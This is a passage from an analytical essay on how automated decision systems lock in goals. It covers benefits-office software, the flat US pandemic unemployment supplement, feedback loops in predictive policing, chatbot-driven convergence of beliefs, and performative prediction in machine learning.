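Programmers could add another rule for people who have just lost their jobs, but Hildebrandt argues that they will always be behind. They would have to foresee every situation that an open-ended word covers without anyone foreseeing it, and the decision trees would grow endlessly. This is what she means by saying that code freezes the future. It also "scales the past", because it applies what people learned from earlier cases to everyone who comes later.

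Hildebrandt argues that even if a machine learning model keeps learning from new data, somebody still has to specify beforehand what the system does with the model's output, for example by setting a threshold. Machine learning also relies on future cases resembling past ones, because models can only be trained on past data. But people change their behaviour, sometimes because of the predictions themselves.

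Hildebrandt's most worrying prediction is that a legislature might restrict the right to challenge an automated system. If code misreads the law often enough, people will sue, and the lawsuits would eat up the savings from automation. The legislature might respond by limiting challenges, and officials could then apply a rule with perfect consistency even though no court had ever tested it against the rest of the law. Hildebrandt offers this series of guesses as a risk. Each step is plausible, but she doesn't present a case in which all of them happened.

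In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (2025), the legal theorists Zsolt Ződi and Mátyás Bódig think that this school of thought overstates how new the situation is. They discuss Hildebrandt together with Roger Brownsword and William Lucy, who has written of the "death of law". Ződi and Bódig agree that law is changing in important ways and expect practical problems in balancing several ways of guiding behaviour, but they don't expect code to replace law. They point out that modern law has always involved more than a rule and a person who obeys it. Officials, companies and professions help to make a rule work, and other rules govern how officials may make rules.

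The school is also divided over whether technology can produce its own kind of norm, different from a legal one. Hildebrandt holds that it can. Ződi and Bódig report that Brownsword disagrees. One of his examples is a golf cart whose satellite positioning keeps it from leaving a set path. In his view, the golfer isn't following any norm, because there is nothing to disobey.

The criticism applies only partly to the benefits office. Ződi and Bódig cover only technology, like the golf cart, that makes breaking a rule impossible or nearly so, and they exclude the automation of official decisions. But their general point still applies. A benefits program operates inside an agency with a director, a budget and a statute, and a court can still declare the 40 per cent rule unlawful.

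Another, simpler objection is that programmers can edit code, so it freezes the future only until the next release. Written law also freezes outcomes when it uses numbers. If the statute had set the limit at 40 per cent of last month's income, the officer would have had to turn the tenant away with or without a computer. Hildebrandt's argument is strongest where the legislature chose a word that was open to interpretation and the programmers gave it a fixed meaning. A software team has then narrowed the law without a vote, and the people who could reconsider that meaning may not know that anyone has fixed it.

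Much also depends on when the code appears. In *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, Laurence Diver, a legal researcher in the same tradition as Hildebrandt, examines "rules as code", a movement to write laws in a form that computers can use. Diver arranges the proposals along a spectrum. At one end, software only labels legal texts to make them easier to search. At the other, a legislature enacts the code itself and a computer enforces it automatically. Diver finds that few people in the movement want to go that far.

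Some of the proposals might encourage people to review a policy's aims. Pia Andrews and Tim de Sousa, who advocate this approach, want officials to draft the code and the text together so that each can influence the other. A drafter who had to choose a number for "cannot cover their rent" while the bill was still before parliament could ask members what they meant by it. But Diver also describes a less obvious danger, that people may treat a benefits calculator's answers as law even though they have no legal force. A tenant may never apply for the benefit after getting a "no" from the calculator.

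### From the front desk to the design team

Someone other than the front-desk officer decided on the 40 per cent. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described this shift of discretion away from front-line staff in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). They started from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky's argument that "street-level bureaucrats", such as police officers, teachers and welfare workers, in effect make policy because they have so much freedom in how they treat each case.

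Bovens and Zouridis argued that computers had changed large agencies in two stages. In the first, the screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handled cases, but they filled in computer forms that specified what to ask and often what to decide. In the second, the system-level bureaucracy, the computer handled routine cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff built and managed the system or answered questions from the public. Bovens and Zouridis's main examples were the Dutch agencies that awarded student grants and collected traffic fines.

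The freedom to decide passed to the people who turned the law into software, such as system designers and the lawyers who advised them. Hildebrandt says that in machine learning, similarly, whoever chooses the facts that the model may consider gains the power to interpret. If an agency automates that choice too, she adds, the interpretation is buried even deeper in the design.

Automation has advantages. Two students with the same circumstances get the same grant, and an official who dislikes one of them can't do much about it. The street-level workers Lipsky described were often unfair, and this was hard to detect because it was spread over thousands of small encounters.

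Automation makes the goal harder to review because the agency loses a source of information. An officer who meets tenants every day notices when a rule produces absurd results, and can bend it or complain to a manager. A designer sees the tenants as rows in a table. Suppose ten officers each deal with one case a month like that of the tenant who lost her job. Under the paper system, all ten officers would soon have a grievance about the rule. After automation there are still ten such tenants a month, but each gets a letter and nobody in the office has to meet them.

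Two Dutch agencies are too few to show how often discretion shifts from staff to system designers. Student grants and traffic fines suit full automation unusually well because the relevant facts are already in official records. In work that needs more judgement, staff may keep control in practice. In the pilot described by Liu and colleagues, the caseworkers who ignored an employment tool kept all their discretion. The shift to designers describes mass administration better than it describes a system whose advice people are free to disregard.

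### The 600-dollar supplement

In all these mechanisms, software distorts an existing policy. Sometimes lawmakers instead adjust a policy to suit existing software. This happened in the United States in March 2020, when Congress decided to raise unemployment benefits as the pandemic was closing businesses.

American states run their own unemployment insurance and typically pay about half of a worker's former wage, up to a limit. Lawmakers wanted to make up the rest. The natural way was to calculate a separate supplement for each person, but the states, some of which ran benefits on decades-old software, said individual amounts would take six to eight months to set up. Congress therefore gave every recipient the same $600 a week, roughly the difference between the average wage and the average benefit.

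An average can differ greatly from any individual case. The figures below are for two hypothetical workers in a state that pays half of the former wage, up to 450 dollars.

| | Lower-paid worker | Higher-paid worker |
|---|---|---|
| Former weekly wage | 500 | 1,500 |
| State benefit | 250 | 450 |
| Supplement needed to replace the wage | 250 | 1,050 |
| Benefit with the flat 600 | 850 | 1,050 |
| Share of former wage | 170% | 70% |

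Like the lower-paid worker, about three quarters of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned in their jobs, according to Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra's *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (2020).

Old software clearly influenced the law in this case, but the four-part test gives a mixed answer on whether this was harmful, path-dependent lock-in. Real alternatives had existed, since states could have built or bought more flexible systems in earlier decades. The other conditions are harder to meet. It is easy to imagine a self-reinforcing mechanism in which each new benefit rule adds another patch to the old program and fewer programmers understand it each year. But legislatures may also have just declined to spend money on computers that few voters ever see, which would be neglect and not path dependence. The test also requires that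 change had become harder over time, which the figure of "six to eight months" doesn't establish because it was measured at only one moment.

Even the harm is disputable. The flat sum missed the aim of replacing wages, but it reached people while they needed it, and an exact payment in October would have done little to help with April's rent. Some lawmakers were also happy for low-paid workers to receive more than they had earned. Given what Congress could do in March 2020, the 600 dollars looks like a reasonable decision made in a hurry.

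Later events suggest that haste was not the full explanation. In July 2020 Senate Republicans proposed a supplement that would bring people up to 70 per cent of their former wages, with a flat 200 dollars until states were ready, but it didn't pass. Congress approved another supplement in December, a flat 300 dollars, and extended it at the same amount in March 2021. By December nine months had passed, more time than the states had originally asked for. If the emergency had been the only obstacle, states that started work in the spring could have been paying individual amounts by then.

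States had little reason to start rebuilding their software, because each supplement was due to expire within months and might be gone before the work was finished. This created a kind of trap. Congress kept choosing flat sums because states couldn't handle anything else, which gave states no reason to learn. It falls short of the test because nothing in the cycle grew stronger with each repetition. A single law promising individual supplements for several years, with money for the programming, might have ended it.

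The software also fixed less in this case than the first premise suggests. It limited how Congress could replace lost wages, but Congress could still say that this was its goal, and everyone involved could see that a flat sum was a rough substitute.

### Is software easier to correct than people?

The best-known objection to the premise comes from the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the 2019 study that uncovered the healthcare problem. In a *New York Times* essay that year, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, he compared the study with an experiment that he and the economist Marianne Bertrand had published in 2004. They had sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising jobs, and the résumés with typically White names received about 50 per cent more calls than identical ones with typically Black names.

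Both studies found discrimination, but Mullainathan thought they differed enormously in what could be done about it. The résumé experiment took months of covert work and left no obvious remedy, because nobody knows how to change the way thousands of recruiters respond to a name. With the health score, the researchers could run the data through the model, find the faulty target and build a better version themselves.

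Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein made the legal version of the argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). When a manager turns someone down, even the manager may not know the true reason. With a prediction model, an investigator can examine the choice of target, inputs and past records, change one of them and see who would have been treated differently. The four say this requires laws that make institutions keep the relevant records and hand them over.

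This argument is a strong reply to the claim that automation always hides a goal. A hospital that let its doctors choose patients might have favoured White patients just as much, and no one could have fixed that by changing a column of data. The argument also treats what Hildebrandt complains about as an advantage, because once programmers have had to write "40 per cent of last month's income", a critic has something specific to challenge.

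But the objection combines two properties, being open to inspection and being easy to change, that were separate in this section's cases. Outsiders couldn't normally see the health score's target, but the researchers changed it quickly once they could see it. The unemployment systems' rules were public law and everyone knew what was wrong with them, yet states still said they needed most of a year to make changes. A model that learns from data may be easy to give a new target, because retraining makes most of the necessary changes. A program of hand-written rules with decades of amendments may be explicit line by line and still very hard to alter safely.

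By 1972, Weizenbaum had described the large programs on which governments and armies relied as "enormous patchworks of programming techniques", with no theory behind them that anyone could state. By the time such a program was in use, most of the people who wrote it had moved on. Its objective is somewhere in the code, but a critic who saw the code would learn little about the objective.

Code also shows a system's target without showing the goal behind it. An inspector who examined the health score would have found an accurate prediction of cost. The inspector could have seen the fault only by knowing that the programme was meant for the sickest patients, which isn't in the code. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they had medical records to compare with the scores.

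Comparing software with people is also difficult. A manager in a small unemployment office could tell the clerks on Friday to use a new formula from Monday, which no state could do with its computers. But those clerks could not have coped with the spring of 2020, when more than six million Americans made new claims in a single week. People also change their behavior much more easily when they are given an instruction they understand and accept than when they have to correct a prejudice they don't know they have. Mullainathan compares recruiters, who are a hard case for human correction, with a health score that is close to the easy case for software.

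His side is right when the system is a trained model, the institution has data on a better target, and someone with authority over the system wants to review it. The critics are right when the rules are old and tangled, a supplier keeps the model secret, or nobody has collected the data a different target would need.

The benefits office is somewhere between the two. With the right data, its analysts could train a model in an afternoon to find underpaid tenants, but its files come from investigators who were looking for overpayments. To get the missing data, the office could check 200 randomly chosen claims for both underpayments and overpayments. At three hours each, that would take 600 hours, or about four months of one investigator's time. This is a modest amount of work for an office that pays a thousand households every month, but the director would first have to want to know how many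 tenants the office was underpaying.

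## When a system's decisions determine its evidence

With its threshold at 20, the benefits office investigates 200 of its 1,000 claims and finds 60 overpayments. The director sees that 30% of the investigations found an overpayment and concludes that the system works. The 800 claims that nobody investigated contain another 40 overpayments, but the director would see the same 30% if they contained 400.

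Selective observation means that a system's decisions determine which cases people look at, so they get no evidence about the others. This is one way a system's results can seem to confirm its goal, as the second premise of the argument states. Employers face the same problem because they learn how well people work only by hiring them.

Researchers have closely analysed selective observation in predictive policing, where police use past records to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, the term "predictive policing" caught on in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on crime forecasts.

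PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, adapted its method from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. The method uses only recorded crimes, each of which raises the predicted rate in its area for a while. The rate is μ + Σ θω·e^(−ωt), where μ is the area's background rate, the sum runs over past recorded crimes, t is the time since each one, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is the rate at which the effect fades.

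Missing evidence is harder to notice in policing than in a benefits office. A benefits claim that nobody reviewed has no result, so analysts know to leave it out when they retrain the model. A street that no officer visited may have a recorded crime count of zero, the same as a street without crime.

### Two neighbourhoods and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. In their model, an urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds a ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is therefore both the department's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol.

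The model is generous to the police. The officer has no prejudices and finds crime at each area's true rate.

Suppose that the two areas have equal crime rates. The correct split is then even, but the urn does not tend towards it. In each run, the share of red balls eventually settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution, Beta(n_r, n_b), where n_r and n_b are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. A second run would therefore settle at a different value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

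Starting with more records makes the result more predictable but not more accurate. In the Oakland data that Ensign and colleagues used, the two areas with the most recorded drug incidents had 609 and 379. If their true rates were equal, the first area's share of an urn with those starting numbers would settle at about 62 per cent, give or take a point or two. On average, the urn reproduces the disparity in the old records and doesn't enlarge it.

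Even a slight difference in rates is amplified. With rates of 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, Ensign and colleagues show that all the patrols eventually go to B. If the urn is evenly split, the probability that the next ball added is black is 0.11/(0.10 + 0.11), or 52.4 per cent. Once black balls make up 52.4 per cent of the urn, that probability rises to 54.8 per cent. The chance of adding a black ball is always higher than the current share of black balls, so their share drifts towards 100 per cent.

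The theorem doesn't specify how fast the drift happens, and it can be extremely slow. If the crime rates differ by one point, the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, and we ignore chance, B needs more than 35 years of daily patrols to reach a 60 per cent share, and billions of years to reach 90 per cent.

Discarding old records makes the process much faster, because recent patrols then account for more of the data. PredPol does this by training on a limited period. Ensign and colleagues imitated it by giving each ball in the urn a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every round. They estimated that the two Oakland areas had 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, so the first should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share converged to 100 per cent.

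### Adding the crimes that residents report

Police also hear about crimes from the public. In the model, these reports come in from both areas wherever the officer happens to be, so they pull the estimate back towards the truth. Ensign and colleagues give discovered crimes a weight w_d and reported crimes a weight w_r, which add up to 1. A's long-run share of patrols is then

x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ]

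where λ* is A's true share of crime and κ = w_r(r_A + r_B) / w_d(d_B − d_A). The r terms are the rates at which residents report crime in each area, and the d terms are the rates at which a visiting officer discovers it. When κ is large, reports count for much more than the difference in discoveries, and x* is close to the true share.

Suppose crime rates are 10 per cent in A and 30 per cent in B, with equal weights. Then κ is (0.5 × 0.4)/(0.5 × 0.2) = 2, so x* is 1.5 − √(2.25 − 0.5), or about 0.177. A ends up with about 17.7 per cent of patrols, although it has 25 per cent of the crime.

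Even a department that started with the correct split would drift away from it. B has three times as much crime as A and gets three times as many patrols, so the officer discovers nine times as many crimes there. Residents report only three times as many crimes in B as in A. A supplies 19.2 per cent of the new records from both sources combined, so its share of patrols starts to fall. That share stops falling at 17.7 per cent, where it equals A's share of new records.

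The formula also gives the result for other weights with the same crime rates:

| Weight on residents' reports | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 17.7% |
| 90% | 24.0% |
| 100% | 25% |

So a department could avoid the feedback by ignoring crimes its own officers discover, if residents reported crime equally readily everywhere, but they often don't. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims. In that simulation, districts where fewer victims went to the police got fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they had.

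### Repairing the estimate

The urn's estimates go wrong because the department counts crimes without adjusting for how often it patrolled each area. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the discoveries. When the officer finds a crime in one area, the department keeps the record with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols.

Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10 per cent but A gets 90 per cent of patrols. Over 1,000 days, the officer finds about 90 crimes in 900 visits to A and 10 crimes in 100 visits to B. The department keeps a tenth of A's records and nine tenths of B's, which leaves nine from each area.

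This works for any split of patrols. If x is A's share of patrols, the department adds records from A at the rate x × λ_A × (1 − x) and records from B at the rate (1 − x) × λ_B × x, where λ_A and λ_B are the true crime rates. Both expressions contain x(1 − x), so their ratio is λ_A / λ_B, whatever the value of x. Survey statisticians similarly give more weight to people who were less likely to be sampled.

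If the department also uses residents' reports, it should filter only what its patrols discover, because the reports don't depend on the patrols. It also has to give full weight to reports from the area without a patrol, or the estimate will still be wrong.

A police force could apply the filter without access to the vendor's code, because it changes only the incoming records. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated runs of a year each. The predictions were still noisy with the filter, but they fluctuated around the correct split instead of varying wildly from run to run, as they did without it.

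The filter doesn't help in an area that officers never visit, because there are no discoveries to keep. It also can't correct for how officers behave once they arrive. If they write up teenagers in one area for something they would ignore in the other, the difference stays in the data. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work once reports and discoveries no longer reflect the true crime rates.

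Their model also assumes that an area with a quarter of the crime should get a quarter of the police. They defend this in a footnote with a special case, a city that has exactly enough officers to stop all its crime. The correction gives the department a better estimate of where crime happens, but doesn't address whether patrols should be proportional to crime.

Other goals would lead to different patrols. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) defines equity in terms of the chance that police discover a crime once somebody has committed it. In the example with rates of 10 and 30 per cent, the corrected urn sends the officer to B three times as often as to A, so someone who commits a crime in B is three times as likely to get caught as someone who commits one in A. To make those chances equal, police would have to patrol both areas equally, however much the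 crime rates differed.

A police force might instead want to prevent as much harm as possible. The urn model can't represent that goal because it counts all crimes equally, so a stolen bicycle adds one ball, the same as a stabbing.

### Oakland's drug records

Ensign and colleagues built on a simulation of Oakland, California, in Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). That paper compared police records of drug crime in the city with an independent estimate of where drug users lived. The estimate combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

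Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, while drug arrests were concentrated in largely non-white, poor neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard. Those neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and noted which parts of the city it would have marked for extra patrols. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at one and a half times the white rate, although estimated drug use was similar across the groups. It was reproducing a pattern already in the records, without any feedback from its own decisions.

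To study feedback, the researchers added 20 per cent to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and included the extra crimes in the data for later days. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted places grew much wider than it had without the extra crimes. The 20 per cent was an assumption, so the simulation doesn't show how much more crime real officers would record. It does show that the algorithm would treat the extra records as evidence that it had chosen the right places.

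PredPol objected that it didn't predict drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively, as Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports. This is a fair objection to treating the Oakland study as a test of the commercial product, and The Markup (2021) also notes that the study used no actual PredPol predictions. But PredPol also made a significant concession by agreeing that some police records are unsuitable for prediction.

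In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied to critics who said that people don't always take drugs where they live. Lum answered that about 65 per cent of the incidents concerned possession and that most drug use happens indoors, often in private homes. The feedback result also doesn't depend on the map of drug users. Even if the police started with perfectly representative records, the extra discoveries in targeted places would make those records unrepresentative.

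### The Los Angeles experiment

Unlike the simulations, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) studied real officers following real predictions. It used arrest records from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm or from a police analyst, and the officers didn't know which.

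The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which mostly come from victims. The comparison covered 261 days with an analyst's map and 249 with the algorithm's.

Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. In the Southwest division, for instance, Black people accounted for 66 per cent of the arrests studied on analyst days and 67 per cent on algorithm days. The total number of arrests in each division didn't change significantly either. Inside the boxes, however, arrests rose sharply:

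| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

(The North Hollywood figures are adjusted because it had fewer algorithm days.) The algorithm's boxes also contained about two to three times as many reported crimes, so arrests per crime stayed level or fell. Brantingham and colleagues take this as a sign that the algorithm was better at finding crime and that police weren't making more arrests for the same amount of crime.

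There were too few arrests inside the boxes to rule out a moderate racial effect. In Southwest, the Black share of arrests was 70 per cent in the analyst's boxes and 76 per cent in the algorithm's. In Foothill, it was 2 of 33 arrests and 9 of 61, respectively. These differences could easily be due to chance, and the statistical test found nothing significant, but it could have missed a real difference of a few percentage points.

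The trial also compared the algorithm only with human analysts. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that if Los Angeles police were already arresting Black and Latino people out of proportion to their offending, and did so equally with both maps, the comparison would show no difference. They had no data on stops and searches that didn't end in arrest. By their figures, arrests made up about 1.6 per cent of the force's 1.5 million yearly contacts with the public, so the study left out most of the police contact that residents of targeted blocks would experience.

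The trial also couldn't detect a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days were mixed at random within the same divisions, so any change that patrols made to the crime records would have affected both kinds of day. Semsar and colleagues point out that the study didn't examine where police ended up after long use of the system.

The Markup points out that PredPol's founders conducted the arrest study, which is a reason to treat it with care but not to dismiss a randomised design. The results are also easier to reconcile with those from Oakland than they appear in the debate between the two sides, because the data differed. Lum and Isaac used records of drug crime, which depend heavily on where police look, while the Los Angeles algorithm used thefts that victims report. Brantingham and colleagues write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses arrests or crimes that police have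 discretion over.

### Did the software make things worse?

Police have long practised hot-spot policing, sending officers to wherever recent crime was densest, and this can create the same feedback loop even when a commander uses a paper map instead of software. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare PredPol's method with simpler hot-spot maps. They tried eight settings, varying the number of officers, the types of crime, and whether residents reported any of it. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime in the neighbourhood where they were stationed.

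PredPol's method detected the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings. It also started out fairer, coming closest in five settings to giving Black and White neighbourhoods the same average share of police. But inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight settings with PredPol, compared with six for hot-spot maps based on the past month and three for maps based on a longer history.

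The direction of the bias depended on the data. PredPol shifted police towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but mostly towards White neighbourhoods when it used records of all crimes. The simulation treats Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes and assumes the same reporting rate everywhere, so it can't measure any bias that was already in the records. It still gives reason not to assume that every city will repeat Oakland's pattern, or that switching off the software would end the feedback.

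By the four-part test, a loop like this has a self-reinforcing mechanism but isn't necessarily lock-in. It may be easy to leave, since a police chief could redraw the patrol map tomorrow. But the chief would see no reason in the records to redraw it, because officers keep finding crime where they patrol.

### From street corners to drivers

Some of the most contested uses of police prediction in the United States in 2025 and 2026 involved drivers. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes a US Border Patrol programme that the Associated Press revealed in 2025. Software scans records from automatic licence-plate readers and flags cars whose driving patterns look suspicious, so that officers can pull them over. Laperruque also cites a September 2025 case in which an officer stopped a woman on a road trip through several states and said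 her driving pattern had been flagged.

Border Patrol units in the programme apparently analyse Americans' financial activity as well as driving records, according to a 404 Media report relayed in a September 2026 post on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page. The units pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of a specific crime.

Selective observation makes such a programme hard to judge. Officers will find something illegal in some of the cars they search, but that means little unless they know how often they would find it in the cars they don't search. The benefits office could check claims at random, but the police would have to stop and search drivers without suspicion.

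The Home Office announced a £115 million investment in January 2026 to speed up the use of AI across all 43 police forces in England and Wales, according to Open Rights Group's campaign page *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*. The plans include administrative tools as well as live facial recognition, and IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) reports that a national hub could free up 3,000 officers for frontline work. Campaigners called public meetings that autumn about the "crime-predicting" tools already in use.

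The R Street Institute wrote in July 2026 that the older, place-based kind of prediction still had promise despite mixed results, if police confirmed that their tools worked and added safeguards.

### When chatbots repeat people's beliefs

A similar loop might affect what people believe. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people estimating the same quantity, each using their own noisy measurements and the answers of a shared chatbot. The chatbot learns from their beliefs and tells them the combined result. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice.

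Whether this does lasting damage depends on how much the chatbot and the people trust each other's stated confidence. Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the chatbot's trust in each person, and λ₂ each person's trust in the chatbot. If the chatbot's confidence rises by one unit, each person's rises by λ₂, which then raises the chatbot's by another (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. The group finds the truth if that product is 1 or less, but if it is above 1, the added confidence grows with every cycle until it outweighs any new measurements and the group becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 when both levels of trust are just above 0.1, though people may well trust a source less as the group behind it gets larger.

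Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 language-model agents, which discussed four topics from a Reddit debating forum with a language-model "authority". On every topic, the agents' opinions started spread out and ended bunched near one extreme. The agents were told how much to trust the authority and got no new evidence from the world, so it's unclear how closely real people would resemble them.

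Data from real users was mixed. The researchers measured the variety of concepts in a year of ChatGPT conversations involving 167,062 people. By their main measure, which covered moral, political and religious concepts, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. But the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version of a model arrived. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six of their measures suggested less variety after updates, though only two were statistically significant. They aren't certain what caused the drops.

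Lock-in here means that a false belief becomes permanent, which is different from an institution finding a system too costly to leave. The chatbot in the model doesn't decide who gets a benefit or a visit from the police, and it doesn't stop anyone from gathering evidence. People keep making accurate measurements but give them too little weight, so they could escape the false belief by trusting the chatbot less. A police department that has stopped patrolling an area has no such measurements and has to send an officer there to get some.

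## When acting on a prediction makes it come true

In the urn model, patrols change crime records but not crime itself. Other decisions change the outcome being predicted. For example, charging a "risky" borrower a higher interest rate makes them more likely to default.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton named this effect and defined it as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. He gave the example of an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They queue to withdraw their money, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton wrote that this "perpetuates a reign of error", because anyone who believed the rumour can now cite the failure as proof.

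Merton's main concern was race in America. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying they were strikebreakers. Merton thought the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, because after the First World War thousands of Black workers could find few jobs except those that employers offered during strikes. As evidence, he noted that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had since admitted Black workers.

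Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at first. A statistical prediction is rarely simply true or false, so a looser definition works better for automated systems: a prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it helps bring about the outcome it predicted. Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds that at least some of the people involved must misunderstand their own part in the outcome and assume the belief was true all along. Biggs also stresses that such prophecies are difficult to demonstrate.

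When people act on a prediction and it comes true, it might have come true anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome came about. Suppose doctors expect a patient to die, withdraw treatment, and the patient dies. With treatment, the patient might have recovered or might have died a week later. The hospital's records look the same in both cases, so the doctors can't tell from them whether treatment would have saved the patient.

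Suppose the benefits office suspends a tenant's housing supplement during an investigation that finds nothing wrong. To pay the rent, she takes evening shifts at short notice. When the payments resume, her income no longer matches her file, and the next investigation finds an overpayment. The overpayment is real, and a random check, which corrects for selective observation, would find it too. No one could tell that the office had helped cause it without knowing what the tenant would have done if the payments had continued.

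### Data that depend on the model

Machine learning normally assumes that data come from a source the model can't affect. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a theory without that assumption. They call a prediction performative if it influences its own target, and they write D(θ) for the data that people produce while a model with settings θ is in use. The model's performative risk is its average error on those data:

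PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here Z is one person's record, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is about that record. The problem is difficult because θ appears twice, so when analysts change the model, they also change the data on which they will judge it.

When a model's predictions change the behavior it predicts, the model can be good in two senses. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own deployment produces. Analysts can check stability with the records they have, but to check optimality they would need to know how people would have reacted to models that nobody has deployed.

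Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The same arithmetic applies to an invented example of a bank with two equally large groups of borrowers. If everyone paid the same interest rate, 70 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second would miss a payment. The bank charges more interest to borrowers with a high predicted risk and less to those with a low one. For each percentage point the prediction for a group is above or below 50 per cent, the share of that group who actually miss a payment rises or falls by a quarter of a point.

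The first model learns from the old records and predicts 70 per cent for the first group. The higher interest rate pushes the true figure to 75. The analysts retrain the model, which now predicts 75, and the true figure rises to 76.25. After a few more rounds, the predicted and true figures match at about 76.7 per cent for the first group and 23.3 per cent for the second, and retraining no longer changes the model.

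A model that predicted 90 per cent for the first group and 10 for the second would be wrong, because the true rates would be 80 and 20. Yet its average squared error would be 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, and no other model of this type would do better. (The stable model's predictions are μ/(1 − ε) from a half and the best model's are μ/(1 − 2ε), where μ is the original distance, 0.2, and ε is the strength of the feedback, 0.25.) The exaggerated predictions push the two groups' rates further apart, which makes borrowers easier to predict. In this theory, the best model is therefore the one that predicts with the least error, even if the bank achieves this by making more of its risky customers miss payments.

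### When retraining settles

In the bank example, each round of retraining leaves a quarter of the remaining distance to the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss (how sharply the error grows as analysts move away from the best settings), and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round shrinks the distance to the stable model by a factor of at least εβ/γ. If that factor is 1 or more, retraining may swing back and forth for ever.

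When feedback is weak and the loss is well behaved, every stable model is close to a best one. So a bank whose interest rates barely affect its borrowers can retrain as usual and end up with nearly the lowest error possible.

Under this condition there is only one stable model, so retraining reaches it from any starting point. That counts against path dependence, at least in the model, whereas each run of the urn settles at its own split. But retraining doesn't change what the model is meant to predict, so a benefits office that starts with a bad model of overpayments may end up with only a better model of overpayments.

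When feedback is strong, repeated retraining can make predictions grow without limit. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with high predictions. If the watch time is the video's quality plus twice the prediction, each round of retraining doubles the previous prediction and adds the quality.

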